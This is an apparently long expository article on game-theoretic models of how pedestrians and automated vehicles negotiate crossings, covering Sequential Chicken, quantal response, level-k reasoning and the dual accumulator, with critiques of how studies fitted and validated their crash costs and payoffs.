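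They say that good results in both cities confirm that the model transfers. But they fitted the weights separately in each city, so only the model's structure transferred. Anyone using the model in a third city will probably need local recordings to fit the weights.

### A checklist for validation

1. **Hold out whole scenes, people and places.** *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* used 572 data points, but they came from only 27 pedestrians. Splitting such data point by point would put the same person in both the fitting and the test set.
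2. **Finish all the choices before opening the held-out data.** This includes selecting features, rewriting formulas and choosing the leader, as well as fitting weights.
3. **Use every scene for testing once if there are few.** In ten-fold cross-validation, the builder divides the scenes into ten parts and holds out each part in turn. With the 104 Hamburg scenes, this would have tested 198 pedestrian decisions instead of 58.
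4. **Have two people label the recorded actions independently.** If they often disagree about whether a pedestrian decelerated or deviated, no model can be expected to get that distinction right.
5. **Publish the full decision table, with the constant guess beside it.** Recall for each action and balanced accuracy should accompany the overall accuracy.
6. **Give the model only what a simulator would know.** Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, fitted ten parameters to each of 819 vehicles and reproduced their paths with an average error of 1.00 metre. On 96 held-out vehicles, with only the route known, the error was 7.42 metres.
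7. **Compare the game with simpler rivals on the same data.** These should include a logit model, straight-line movement and the same simulator without the game. In their cross-validation, Khakpour and colleagues found that the game beat a version in which drivers act independently by only 0.33 metres. Kalantari and colleagues compared four kinds of game on one simulator experiment, which also shows whether a different solution method would do better.
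8. **Fit the model again on resampled scenes.** If the weights change a lot from one sample to the next, the data do not determine them, and a tester should run the AV against several of the fitted versions.
9. **Check gaps and collisions as well as average positions.** The simulated encounters should have a similar spread of PETs to the recorded ones, and about the same share in which the pedestrian goes first.
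10. **Look for known habits of real pedestrians.** *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compares models on ten such patterns, covering how people start to cross, how they adapt on the road and how they handle several lanes. For example, people are more likely to set off if a car stops further from the crossing. A model can match average positions and still miss this, and an AV's braking would then have no effect on the simulated pedestrian where it would on a real one.
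11. **State the speeds, layouts and crowd sizes in the data.** A tester who goes beyond them should treat the results as untested, however well the model did on the original street.

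## Letting both sides decide again as they approach

In GSFM, each conflict is a single game and neither side reconsiders afterwards, but real people do. For example, a pedestrian sets off, sees that the car isn't slowing and holds back, or both sides slow down, notice it and set off again together. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) point out in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* that two polite road users can be almost as dangerous as two pushy ones, because they get closer and closer while each tries to yield.

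*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) proposed Sequential Chicken for this kind of encounter. The model replaces the single decision with a series of small games, one for each step of the approach.

### Boxes, turns and seconds

The model divides each side's path into boxes, numbered by distance from the crossing point, and divides time into turns. In every turn, both sides simultaneously choose to go slow (one box) or fast (two boxes). They see each other's positions but cannot signal, swerve or stop. Fox and colleagues left out stopping because if both sides could stop, they might wait for ever. They kept the choices simultaneous because alternating them would decide the winner in advance.

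The player who arrives later loses time, and both players lose much more in a crash. Earlier versions of the model had separate numbers for the value of a turn and the penalty for a crash, but only their ratio affects behaviour. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, by Soni and Fox, therefore measures both in seconds. A crash penalty of 100 seconds means that a player would accept a 100-second delay to avoid a certain crash, or a one-second delay to avoid a 1% risk of one. The model counts a crash, which can be a near miss as well as contact, when both players are in box 0 or box 1 at the same time. The crash zone is two boxes long because a fast player could jump over a single box.

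Let *v*(*y*, *x*) be the pair of payoffs the two sides can expect when the car is *y* boxes away and the pedestrian *x* boxes away, provided both play the equilibrium from then on. One turn later, they will be in one of four positions:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
| **Car fast** | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

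This is an ordinary payoff matrix, and *v*(*y*, *x*) is what each side gets in its Nash equilibrium. The definition is recursive because the entries are values of later games. Both sides always move forward, so every series of games ends in a crash or with someone getting past, and those payoffs are known. A program works backwards from these endings and stores the chance of going slow for every pair of positions. During the encounter, it only has to look up that chance.

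Some of these small games have several equilibria, as plain Chicken does. Fox and colleagues choose between them with a method they call meta-strategy convergence. It starts from an equal mixture of the reasonable equilibria, then has each simulated player respond repeatedly to the other's past play until their strategies settle. When the two sides are equally far away and have the same payoffs, this produces the mixed equilibrium, in which both go slow with the same probability.

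### Three boxes away

Suppose the car and the pedestrian are both three boxes from the crossing point. If both go fast, they land in box 1 and crash. If both go slow, they land in box 2, and every move from there takes them into box 1 or box 0, so they crash a turn later. But if the car goes slow and the pedestrian goes fast, the car is in box 2 and she is in box 1. She goes fast again and is past before the car arrives. If their choices are reversed, the car passes first.

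If a turn lasts one second, going slow once costs half a second, because it leaves the road user one box behind. Let *C* be the crash cost in seconds and *p* the probability that the other side goes slow. Going slow then costs *pC* + 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, and going fast costs (1 − *p*)*C*. The two are equal when

*p* = (*C* − 0.5) / (2*C* − 0.5)

This is 45% for a crash cost of 3 seconds and 49.9% for 100 seconds. When a crash is much worse than a delay, all that matters is doing the opposite of the other side. Neither side knows what the other will do, so each picks either action with a probability of about half, and they crash about half the time.

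Most encounters never get that far, because one side has usually yielded earlier. Working outwards under the same assumptions gives these chances of going slow when both sides are equally far away:

| Boxes from the crossing point | Crash cost 3 seconds | Crash cost 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 50% |
| 5 | 36% | 59% |
| 7 | 25% | 59% |
| 9 | 16% | 56% |
| 11 | 10% | 50% |
| 15 | 4% | 27% |
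| 21 | 1% | 6% |

Soni and Fox describe the chance of yielding as rising gradually towards one half as the players approach each other. This is true for the smaller crash penalty, but with the larger one the chance rises somewhat above one half on the way. The larger penalty mainly makes players start yielding further away, and it makes little difference at the last moment. Once one player has gone slow while the other went fast, the contest is over and the one in front keeps going.

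The model so far assumes that a crash is equally bad for both sides, but it is clearly worse for a pedestrian than for a car. Published accounts differ on what happens when the model includes this inequality. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reports that the weaker side yields more often. According to Soni and Fox, the pedestrian's chances of yielding stay the same and the car's fall. In the formula above, each side's probability depends on how bad a crash is for the *other* side, as in plain Chicken, so a more vulnerable pedestrian makes the car slightly more likely to yield. The difference presumably comes from how the program chooses between equilibria. Anyone building a simulation in which a crash is worse for one side should check which side becomes more careful.

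### The car that always gives way

Most AVs treat a pedestrian as an obstacle and stop. Pedestrians who notice this can step out every time, and on a busy street the car may hardly move. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem.

There is some evidence that people do exploit such vehicles. Automated minibuses that stopped for anyone in front of them ran in La Rochelle in France and Trikala in Greece. *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) reports that after a few days some pedestrians began stepping out on purpose, about once every three hours, and that some did it for fun. Stops at that rate are a nuisance but far from enough to keep a vehicle from moving. The minibuses were also a novelty, so the trials don't show how often people would do this once such vehicles were common.

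Millard-Ball's argument about cities starts from the same incentive. In his Planetizen summary, he notes that a good way to win at Chicken is to be someone who would rather die than swerve, which a law-abiding AV can never be. Pedestrians have a reason to act unpredictably, because the car will slow down for anyone who might step out, and cyclists can ride in the middle of the lane. He expects AVs to be slow in dense city centres, where people would walk and cycle more. AVs may also delay each other, since one can cut in front of another and the second will brake. If 70,000 people at the Super Bowl each told their car to circle the block slowly until they came out, traffic would stop.

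Millard-Ball considers this as much an opportunity as a fault. Planners could keep traffic fast with fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could accept that pedestrians have the advantage, redesign the streets around them and have cars drop people off at the edge of the centre. Local habits also affect which equilibrium a city reaches. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a street in Rome, where residents cross calmly through traffic while tourists hesitate and dash.

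A simulated pedestrian that plays Sequential Chicken will not freeze an AV in this way. Its chance of going slow depends only on the two positions, and the program calculates that chance by assuming that the car plays the equilibrium too. Even if the AV under test yields a hundred times, the pedestrian is no less likely to yield the next time. To simulate exploitation, a tester has to program the pedestrian to learn from past encounters or to assume that this car always stops.

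### Threats, and the objection to them

Fox and colleagues found that when a car and a pedestrian can signal only through their positions, the best strategies for both must include some chance of a collision. A car that sometimes keeps going gives pedestrians a reason to yield. The chance can be small because people also consider how bad a collision would be. Human drivers do something similar when they drive straight at a pedestrian, or even speed up, to make her go back to the pavement.

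Camara and Fox themselves call this solution undesirable and unethical. An engineer who programs a car to hit someone occasionally has planned the collision, and a court might treat a death as premeditated. They propose replacing the rare collision with a mild penalty that is applied often. Suggestions have included horns and jets of water, but Camara and Fox prefer that the car come uncomfortably close. They draw on the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into an intimate zone up to 0.45 metres, a personal zone up to 1.2 metres and a social zone up to 3.6 metres.

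This does not remove the danger. Camara and Fox divide the space in front of a moving vehicle into three zones. In the farthest, the pedestrian can get clear by herself; in the middle one, she can't, but the vehicle can still brake; and in the nearest, neither can prevent a collision. They match the nearest zone to Hall's personal zone, so a vehicle heading straight for someone at walking pace would have to enter roughly the area where it can no longer stop in order to invade her personal space. It could pass beside her or go more slowly, but the threat would then be weaker. The threat would also work only on people who notice it, and a small child or a blind person may not. The law is unsettled even for mild penalties, because the people who suffer them have not agreed to them.

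The model can still be used in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. But an AV's developer can't assume that pedestrians will yield as they do in the model unless the AV is allowed to behave like the model's car.

### From board games to virtual reality

The model needs a crash cost, and researchers in Leeds and Lincoln have tried to measure one since 2018. They used much the same method up to 2021. They solved the game for many combinations of crash cost and time value, and kept the combination that made the recorded choices most probable. They treated a share of the choices as random because people make mistakes.

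In the first experiment, eight pairs played Sequential Chicken as a board game. Each player started ten squares from the crossing, and both revealed a card marked 1 or 2 at the same time. In three games, they were to avoid a crash and cross as quickly as possible, as if on their way to work. In three more, the first across won two chocolates and the second won one, but neither got any after a crash. The chocolate games produced more crashes, and the fitted crash penalty was close to zero in both versions. This matches the stakes in the chocolate games, where players who crashed got only one chocolate fewer than players who yielded.

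In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues then had nine pairs play the game by moving across a floor marked in 0.4-metre squares. An experimenter called a turn about every two seconds, both players held up a card, and both moved. To the players, a crash was as bad as losing two-thirds of a turn. The researchers had expected them to mind crashing much more. They suggested that people felt safe in a laboratory, treated the task as a race and didn't much mind bumping into a fellow participant.

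In *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues, 2020), pairs of participants walked freely towards the crossing from 6 metres away. The researchers then divided the recordings into boxes of about 0.1 metres and turns of 0.09 seconds. Tracking errors left them with only 14 games from six pairs. A crash was about as bad as a delay of half a turn, or about 0.04 seconds. The earlier result was two-thirds of a turn, but those turns were longer, so it equalled about 1.3 seconds. Camara and Fox's review gives around 3 seconds for pairs walking in the laboratory, which matches neither calculation.

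In *Towards game theoretic AV controllers*, Camara, Dickinson and colleagues used virtual reality to put people in front of a car without risk. Eleven people crossed a virtual road while a car approached from 40 metres away at 15 to 30 kilometres per hour, without ever stopping. The pedestrian got across before the car in only nine of 55 crossings. In the fitted model, a crash was as bad as losing 7.5 turns of 0.02 seconds each, which the researchers took as a sign that people behaved more realistically than in the laboratory. But 7.5 turns is 0.15 seconds, less than the figure for people stepping between squares on a floor.

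The 2021 paper reports three virtual reality experiments, each fitted with a crash cost of 330 and a time value of zero. Because time has no value in these fits, no finite delay is as bad as a crash. Camara, Dickinson and Fox say that their data may not be enough to distinguish a crash cost of 330 from an infinite one. Their first experiment has the same number of people, age range and number of crossings as the 2019 study, so it probably uses the same data. If so, a new analysis changed the delay equivalent to a crash from 0.15 seconds to no finite amount, and the number of pedestrians who crossed first from nine to six.

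The counts of crossings are more informative than the fits. People crossed first in about 10% of encounters with a car that slowed to 15 kilometres per hour at most, and in 34% of encounters with a smaller vehicle that slowed to 4 kilometres per hour. The vehicle's size and the surroundings also differed, but the researchers attributed the difference in crossings to speed.

| Experiment | Data | Crash cost in turns | Crash cost in seconds |
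|---|---|---|---|
| Board game (2018) | 8 pairs, 6 games each | about 0 | about 0 |
| Walking in turns (2018) | 9 pairs, 5 games each | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Walking freely (2020) | 6 pairs, 14 games | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Virtual reality (2019) | 11 people, 55 crossings | 7.5 | 0.15 |
| Virtual reality (2021) | 3 experiments, 273 crossings | no upper limit | no upper limit |
| Physical vehicle (2026) | 27 people, 572 states | about 3 | 3 |

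### The trial with a physical vehicle

The last row comes from Soni and Fox's trial, which followed earlier work described in Soni's thesis, *Game theoretic interactions between pedestrians and autonomous vehicles* (2024). They used OpenPodcar2, a small one-person automated vehicle. The vehicle itself played Sequential Chicken, with an assumed crash cost of 100 seconds, and chose between full and half speed every half second. For safety, its top speed was 0.2 metres per second. Soni and Fox slowed the pedestrians in proportion by having them take small steps, with one foot on each tile. An experimenter rode in the vehicle and held down a handle that cut the power immediately when released.

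Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each. They were told that the vehicle might let them pass or try to pass first, and that after an emergency stop they would count as "dead" and the crossing as failed. The vehicle started closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each one she lost, which kept the two closely matched. Of 5,773 recorded states, 572 had a live conflict, and the pedestrian eventually won in 57% of these. Because the experimenter kept adjusting the starting distance, that percentage is weak evidence of who would win on a street.

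The model fit the recordings best when a crash was set to be as bad as a 3-second delay. Between 4 metres and 1 metre from the crossing point, the predicted chance that a pedestrian has already yielded rises from almost zero to almost one, closely matching the recordings. Below 1 metre, the model predicts that pedestrians who have not yet yielded will do so about half the time, but almost all of them did. Real pedestrians can stop instantly at that distance, and the model does not include that action. Few pedestrians got that close without having yielded, so the error hardly affects the overall fit.

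### Why the cost is only 3 seconds

No one would accept being hit by a car to save 3 seconds. Camara, Romano and colleagues estimate that a real crash is millions of times worse than losing a second of commuting. But the participants never faced that choice, because a vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second would hardly hurt anyone, and they knew that someone was ready to stop it. After each of the three emergency stops, the pedestrian said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would not otherwise have been so aggressive. The worst likely outcome was a failed crossing, and a crossing took only one or two minutes.

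The model's definition of a crash also lowers the figure. The pedestrian's boxes were 0.2 metres long, so the crash zone covered 0.4 metres of her path, and an uncomfortably close pass could count as a crash. Soni and Fox think the 3 seconds may partly measure this loss of personal space. The model has a single penalty for collisions and lost personal space, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

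The number is also hard to read as a preference because the fit assumes that both sides treated a crash as equivalent to a 3-second delay, while the vehicle played as if it were equivalent to a 100-second delay. According to the table above, such a vehicle goes slow in more than half of its turns over much of the approach. A pedestrian who valued a crash at 3 seconds would have done best never to slow down against it, but the participants often did. Either avoiding a crash was worth more than 3 seconds to them, or they had not worked out how readily the vehicle yielded.

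### Copying the number into a simulator

The 3-second crash cost is the only one in this line of work that comes from people facing a real vehicle, so someone who builds a simulated pedestrian might choose it. With this cost, if both sides play the equilibrium from about 20 boxes away, with one-second turns, they end up in the crash zone together in 7% to 18% of evenly matched encounters. The lower figure is for an odd number of boxes and the higher one is for an even number, from which the side that yields has to slow down twice. With a crash cost of 100 seconds, the range is 0.2% to 0.4%. If a simulator used the 3-second cost and counted each of these encounters as a collision, it would report crashes caused mostly by a cautious laboratory protocol, and a developer might blame the AV for them.

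The fitted crash cost is also useless without the boxes and turns that go with it. In the table of probabilities, the column for 100 seconds is roughly the column for 3 seconds moved about eight boxes outwards, or 1.6 metres in the trial, except very near the crossing point. If people had begun to yield that much earlier, the fit would have been around 100 seconds instead of 3. Going from 100 seconds to a million takes about 19 more boxes, or less than 4 metres. A small error in where people start to slow down therefore changes the crash cost enormously, and so does changing the size of the boxes, which Soni and Fox tuned by hand.

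It is safer to copy the model's structure and refit the crash penalty using recordings at the speeds the AV will drive. Soni and Fox suggest separate penalties for coming too close and for actual contact, so that the contact penalty could be realistically large. The simulated pedestrian also needs to be able to stop. Until the penalty has been refitted, a tester can run the AV against pedestrians with crash penalties from a few seconds to a million seconds, and attribute any result that appears only at the low end to the choice of penalty.

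## Allowing for people who do not play the equilibrium

Sequential Chicken lets both sides reconsider, but they still play a Nash equilibrium at every step. When that equilibrium is mixed, each side's probabilities depend only on the other side's payoffs. As a result, the payoffs Kalantari and colleagues use for right of way make pedestrians less likely to go first where pedestrians have priority.

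Real people are unlikely to behave like this, because they would have to work out which probability leaves the other side indifferent. Many people get even much easier calculations wrong. *The Dual Accumulator Model of Strategic Deliberation and Decision Making* (Golman, Bhatia and Kane, 2019) cites an experiment with a number-guessing game in which about half of the participants failed to find the best response, even though they knew that their computer opponents chose at random.

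Behavioural game theory assumes bounded rationality, meaning that people do not always make the best choice because their perception, time and reasoning are limited. Its methods include quantal response, level-k reasoning and the dual accumulator, which all keep the payoff matrix but change how the players choose their actions.

### Quantal response: better actions are likelier, not certain

In a quantal response model people make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If *Q*(*a*) is the payoff a player expects from action *a*, the probability of choosing it is

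*P*(*a*) = e^(λ*Q*(*a*)) / Σ e^(λ*Q*(*b*))

where the sum runs over all the player's actions *b*. The parameter λ measures rationality. At 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always choosing the best action. In a quantal response equilibrium, both sides choose by this formula, and each side's expected payoffs take the other's mistakes into account.

In a milder game of Chicken, a crash is worth −10 to each side, going first is worth 2 and everything else is worth 0. If the car continues with probability *q*, the pedestrian's expected payoff is 2 − 12*q* from continuing and 0 from decelerating. With a λ of 0.3, she continues with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.3(2 − 12*q*))). The car's formula is the same, with her probability in place of *q*. If both start at 50%, applying the formulas repeatedly gives 23%, then 44%, then 27%, and the values settle at 34%.

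Now suppose that a crash costs the pedestrian 20 instead of 10.

| | Mixed Nash equilibrium: pedestrian continues | Car continues | Quantal response: pedestrian continues | Car continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash costs both 10 | 17% | 17% | 34% | 34% |
| Crash costs the pedestrian 20 | 17% | 9% | 3% | 62% |

Under quantal response, the pedestrian, who has more to lose, becomes more careful, and the driver takes advantage of this. This prediction is much closer to Millard-Ball's observation that pedestrians yield to cars even where pedestrians have the right of way.

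The method has two drawbacks in this game. With equal penalties and a λ of 0.3, both sides continue in 12% of encounters, far too many for a simulator. Raising λ reduces the mistakes, but above about 0.38 the symmetric game has three quantal response equilibria. At 0.5, for instance, each side may continue 30% of the time, or either side may continue 67% of the time while the other continues 5% of the time. The builder then has to choose between equilibria again, as in plain Chicken.

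A leader-follower game avoids that choice, because the follower responds to what the leader has done. When a pedestrian is directly ahead of a car that keeps going, GSFM's fitted payoffs are 3 for waiting and 2 for passing behind the car, so she always waits. With quantal response and a λ of 0.3, she would wait 57% of the time and pass behind the other 43%. If the car decelerated, she would pass behind it 23% of the time. GSFM misses most of the Hamburg pedestrians who passed behind. Adding one parameter, λ, would let it produce this behavior, but λ would have to be fitted to the recordings.

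### Level-k reasoning: thinking a few steps ahead

Level-k models assume that people think only a limited number of steps ahead about each other's reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't consider the other player and may, for example, choose at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the one just below.

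In the milder game of Chicken, a level-1 pedestrian expects the car to continue half the time. Continuing would give her 2 − 6 = −4 on average, so she decelerates. A level-2 driver expects her to decelerate and therefore continues, and a level-3 pedestrian decelerates because she expects the driver to continue. The pattern repeats, so players at odd levels decelerate and players at even levels above 0 continue.

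The players' beliefs can therefore be wrong, which the Nash equilibrium rules out. Two level-1 players both stop, and two level-2 players collide because each expects the other to give way. The result depends heavily on what level-0 players do. If they always decelerate, players at every higher level reverse their choices. Engineers have used the method mainly for encounters between vehicles.

### The dual accumulator: values and beliefs that build up together

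Golman and colleagues modeled the deliberation itself. In their dual accumulator model, a player imagines one of the opponent's possible actions and adds the resulting payoff to the running value of each of her own actions. She then imagines one of her own actions and updates the opponent's values in the same way. Actions with higher values come to mind more often, so her preferences and her beliefs about the opponent shape each other. After a limited number of steps, she picks the action with the highest value.

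A short earlier version, Golman and Bhatia's *A Cognitive Model of Strategic Deliberation and Decision Making*, reproduced typical departures from the Nash equilibrium. In the 2019 paper, Golman and colleagues fitted the model to individual players of economic games and predicted play in the games they had left out. It did better than level-k reasoning, the cognitive hierarchy and quantal response, though none of those games involved traffic.

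Kalantari and colleagues changed the model for their crossings. Their players weigh all the opponent's actions at every step instead of imagining one at random, and old values fade as new ones come in. For each side, with *v*(*a*, *b*) as the payoff from action *a* when the other side chooses *b*:

*V*(*a*, *t*) = (1 − ω)·*V*(*a*, *t* − 1) + ω·Σ *P*other(*b*, *t* − 1)·*v*(*a*, *b*)

*P*(*a*, *t*) = e^(λ*V*(*a*, *t*)) / Σ e^(λ*V*(*b*, *t*))

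The parameter ω sets how quickly new values replace old ones. With ω = 0.5, λ = 0.3 and the unequal crash penalties from the example above, the deliberation goes as follows.

| Step | Pedestrian continues | Car continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 21% | 35% |
| 2 | 18% | 41% |
| 3 | 14% | 45% |
| End | 3% | 62% |

At first both sides lean towards waiting. The pedestrian then becomes still more cautious, and the driver, who expects this, turns towards going.

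The final row is the same as in the quantal response table because the version by Kalantari and colleagues ends at a quantal response equilibrium, to within a small tolerance. They stop the process when the probabilities change by less than 0.001 from one step to the next. By then the values have practically settled, and under the first equation they can settle only if each equals the expected payoff. The second equation is then the quantal response formula. The accumulation affects only how long the process takes and, where there are several equilibria, which one it reaches. The original model differs because its values keep adding up without fading and its sampling is random.

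### The Leeds experiment

To compare these ideas with the Nash equilibrium, Kalantari and colleagues linked two simulators at the University of Leeds. The driver sat in a real car body inside a moving dome, while the pedestrian walked in a room with the street projected on its walls and floor. The driver saw the pedestrian as a set of pink spheres that followed markers on the body. Thirty-two drivers each met one of 32 pedestrians in 40 trials. (The paper once gives the number of pairs as 64, which is the number of people.)

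In half the trials, the road had a zebra crossing. The pedestrian waited behind a bus stop and, at a tone, stepped to the kerb, where the driver could see her. The car was then between 3 and 7 seconds from the crossing. The researchers told both people to imagine they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe, and reminded the driver that pedestrians have priority at zebra crossings.

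Pedestrians went first in 836 of 1,279 trials, or 65%. At the zebra crossing, all 32 pedestrians went first when the gap was 5 seconds or more, and nine went first at every gap. At the unmarked crossing, three never went first.

Kalantari and colleagues compared a logit model with four models that each combined one of two sets of payoffs with either the mixed Nash equilibrium or the dual accumulator. One set was Wu's, based on risk and waiting time, and the other was their own adaptation, which included right of way. According to the paper, the adapted payoffs with the dual accumulator cut the error by 70% at the zebra crossing and 67% at the unmarked one, compared with the baseline of Wu's payoffs and the Nash equilibrium. The logit model came second of the five.

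The table below uses figures from Kalantari's thesis. The error is the root mean squared difference between the predicted and observed probabilities that the pedestrian goes first. AIC and BIC combine the fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower scores are better. BIC has the larger penalty here.

| Model | Error, zebra | Error, unmarked | Fitted parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
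| Adapted payoffs, dual accumulator | 0.088 | 0.139 | 162 | 706 | 1,541 |
| Logit | 0.150 | 0.195 | 128 | 885 | 1,544 |
| Wu's payoffs, dual accumulator | 0.209 | 0.290 | 99 | 1,157 | 1,667 |
| Wu's payoffs, Nash (baseline) | 0.262 | 0.339 | 96 | 1,284 | 1,778 |
| Adapted payoffs, Nash | 0.237 | 0.568 | 160 | 1,985 | 2,810 |

These errors give reductions of 66% and 59%, not 70% and 67%. The ranking is the same, but the lower figures are safer to quote unless the researchers confirm the higher ones.

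### How much of the improvement is real

The winning model's 162 parameters consist of five payoff parameters for each pair and two accumulator parameters that all pairs share. Each pair faced only ten conditions, five gaps at each of two crossings, with four trials per condition. Five parameters can fit ten percentages closely, so a good fit is little evidence of how the pair would behave in a new condition. The game model has a clearly better AIC than the logit model, which has four parameters per pair, but their BICs are almost equal.

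Kalantari and colleagues held out no trials or pairs, so the errors they report measure how well each model describes the data it was fitted to. They could easily have left out one pair or one gap at a time.

The comparison between solution methods also favours the dual accumulator, because the researchers restricted the adapted Nash game to narrower parameter ranges to keep its probabilities between 0 and 1. For example, the multiplier *c* for both sides setting off at once could reach 5 with the accumulator but only 2 in the Nash game. At the unmarked crossing, the adapted Nash game had an error of 0.568, whereas a model that always answers 50% can never have an error above 0.5. This is good evidence against using the mixed equilibrium with these payoffs, but doing better than such a poor model is only weak evidence for the accumulator.

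The paper's title says that the encounters are not in line with the Nash equilibrium, but the researchers tested only mixed equilibria. At the zebra crossing, when the gap was 5 seconds or more, every pedestrian went first, as one of the pure equilibria of Chicken predicts.

The time gaps are also confusing. The methods section lists gaps of 3 to 7 seconds, but the results discuss a gap of 2 seconds, which the experiment did not include. According to the thesis, the models use the gap minus one second, the average time the pedestrian took to step up to the kerb. The gaps in the results therefore run from 2 to 6 seconds, and a builder who enters the original gaps into the fitted model will make its simulated pedestrians too willing to cross.

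A later chapter of the thesis comes closer to an independent test. Sensors recorded two zebra crossings in Leeds for a week each, and after checking the video Kalantari kept 562 encounters. He fitted slightly modified versions of all five models to them, this time with one set of parameters for everyone. The error for single encounters was 0.305 for the model with adapted payoffs and the dual accumulator, 0.314 for the logit model and 0.310 for the baseline. The first model's large advantage over the baseline had therefore shrunk to less than 2%. All three still did better than always predicting 76%, the share of pedestrians who went first, which would give an error of about 0.43.

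Kalantari also used the parameters fitted to the 32 simulator pairs to predict the real crossings without refitting. None of the models predicted them well, even though the overall pattern of crossing was similar in the simulator and on the street.

The dual accumulator is meant to predict hesitation as well as choices. In the experiment, the number of steps it needed correlated only weakly (0.21) with the time pedestrians took to set off. In one trial, the model ran for 895 steps and predicted the wrong outcome, while the pedestrian set off within about 1.2 seconds. The model also freezes the situation during these steps, so the car does not come closer.

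### Quantal response at a university crosswalk

*Smart Interaction* (Zhang and Fricker, 2022) fitted a quantal response equilibrium to video of 1,437 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at crossings at Purdue University in Indiana. The streets were one-way, with two lanes, a 25-mile-per-hour limit and signs telling drivers to yield. The driver could yield or not, and the pedestrian could cross or wait.

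The payoffs depend on speeds and distances. A pedestrian who approaches the kerb quickly gains more from crossing, and a fast driver gains more from not yielding. The fitted formulas give the payoffs below for an encounter at average speeds and distances. The pedestrian's payoff is listed first.

| | Driver yields | Driver does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 2.74, 1.86 | 0, −1.07 |
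| **Pedestrian waits** | 0.09, 1.86 | 0.09, 7.84 |

Zhang and Fricker print the pedestrian's payoff for waiting as 1.49, but their own formula gives 0.09. With 0.09, at equilibrium the pedestrian crosses 91% of the time and the driver yields 90% of the time. With 1.49, the figures are 19% and 1%. A small increase in her payoff for waiting makes the driver less sure that she will cross, so the driver yields less, which makes her less willing to cross. These formulas have no separate λ because the fitted weights already set the scale of the payoffs.

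The 0 in the top right cell is a more serious problem for simulation. It is the pedestrian's payoff for stepping out in front of a driver who keeps going, but it is only 0.09 lower than the payoff for waiting. In Zhang and Fricker's worked example, a car is 39 feet (12 metres) from the crossing and travelling at 31 kilometres per hour, so it will arrive in 1.4 seconds. The model predicts that the driver will almost certainly not yield, and gives a 31% probability that the pedestrian will cross anyway. (The printed formulas give 34%.) A simulator that drew its pedestrians' actions from this model would send about a third of them in front of such a car.

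Zhang and Fricker call the probability that a pedestrian crosses and the driver does not yield the "conflict probability", and propose it as a warning signal for automated vehicles. It also covers cases where the car is so far away that the driver has no need to slow down. To check the measure, they compared average conflict probabilities in eight sets of recordings with how often drivers yielded, and found that the probabilities were lower where drivers yielded more often. This is a weak test, since the probability of not yielding is one of the two factors in the formula. They could have counted how often pedestrians actually crossed in front of drivers who did not yield.

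The study does show how an equilibrium can change the effect of a safety measure. Raising the cars' speeds by 10% makes drivers less likely to yield but also makes pedestrians less likely to cross, so the predicted conflict probability hardly changes in most encounters. Modelling each side separately would not capture this. But the result covers only how often conflicts occur, and a faster car does more harm when it hits someone.

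### A vehicle that estimates the pedestrian's rationality

The models so far give the pedestrian a fixed λ. *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents an AV that estimates both her λ and her level of reasoning while she approaches.

Their model combines quantal response with levels of reasoning from 0 to 2. A level-0 player treats the other as a stationary obstacle. Each higher level responds by the quantal response formula to the level just below, although the researchers call the model a cognitive hierarchy. Every 0.8 seconds, the AV simulates possible futures to estimate the payoff of each action at each level. It then compares the pedestrian's speed with what each level would have done and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

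new belief in level *k* = *P*(action | *k*) × old belief in *k* / Σ *P*(action | *j*) × old belief in *j*

The update for λ works the same way, but over a continuous range of values, and it can change the AV's beliefs quickly. Suppose, for simplicity, that the AV considers only two values of λ, 0.1 and 1, and thinks them equally likely. The pedestrian then steps out, although her payoff from waiting would have been 4 higher. A pedestrian with a λ of 0.1 does this 40% of the time, and one with a λ of 1 only 1.8% of the time. After this one observation, the probability the AV assigns to a λ of 1 falls from 50% to 4%.

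Dang and colleagues illustrate the method with three encounters. In the first, the AV was 46 metres away, travelling at 9.3 metres per second. It predicted that the pedestrian would cross and slowed down for her. In the second, it was 34 metres away and predicted that she would wait, which she did. In the third, the distance was again 34 metres, but the researchers programmed her to cross anyway. The AV's estimate of her rationality dropped sharply, and it braked at about 3 metres per second squared.

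Dang and colleagues then ran 100 starting situations from an earlier virtual reality experiment 100 times each. The AV collided with the pedestrian in 15 of the 10,000 runs (0.15%). It yielded in 75% of runs, compared with 51% for the human drivers, but its average speed was slightly higher and its braking gentler. The AV is better described as more cautious than the human drivers because it yielded much more often, though Dang and colleagues write that it closely resembles real driving.

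These runs don't show that updating λ helped, because none of them used an AV that kept λ fixed for comparison. The simulated pedestrian also reasoned the way the AV assumed, so the AV's model of her was right by construction. Real pedestrians, or ones simulated with a different model, would be a harder test.

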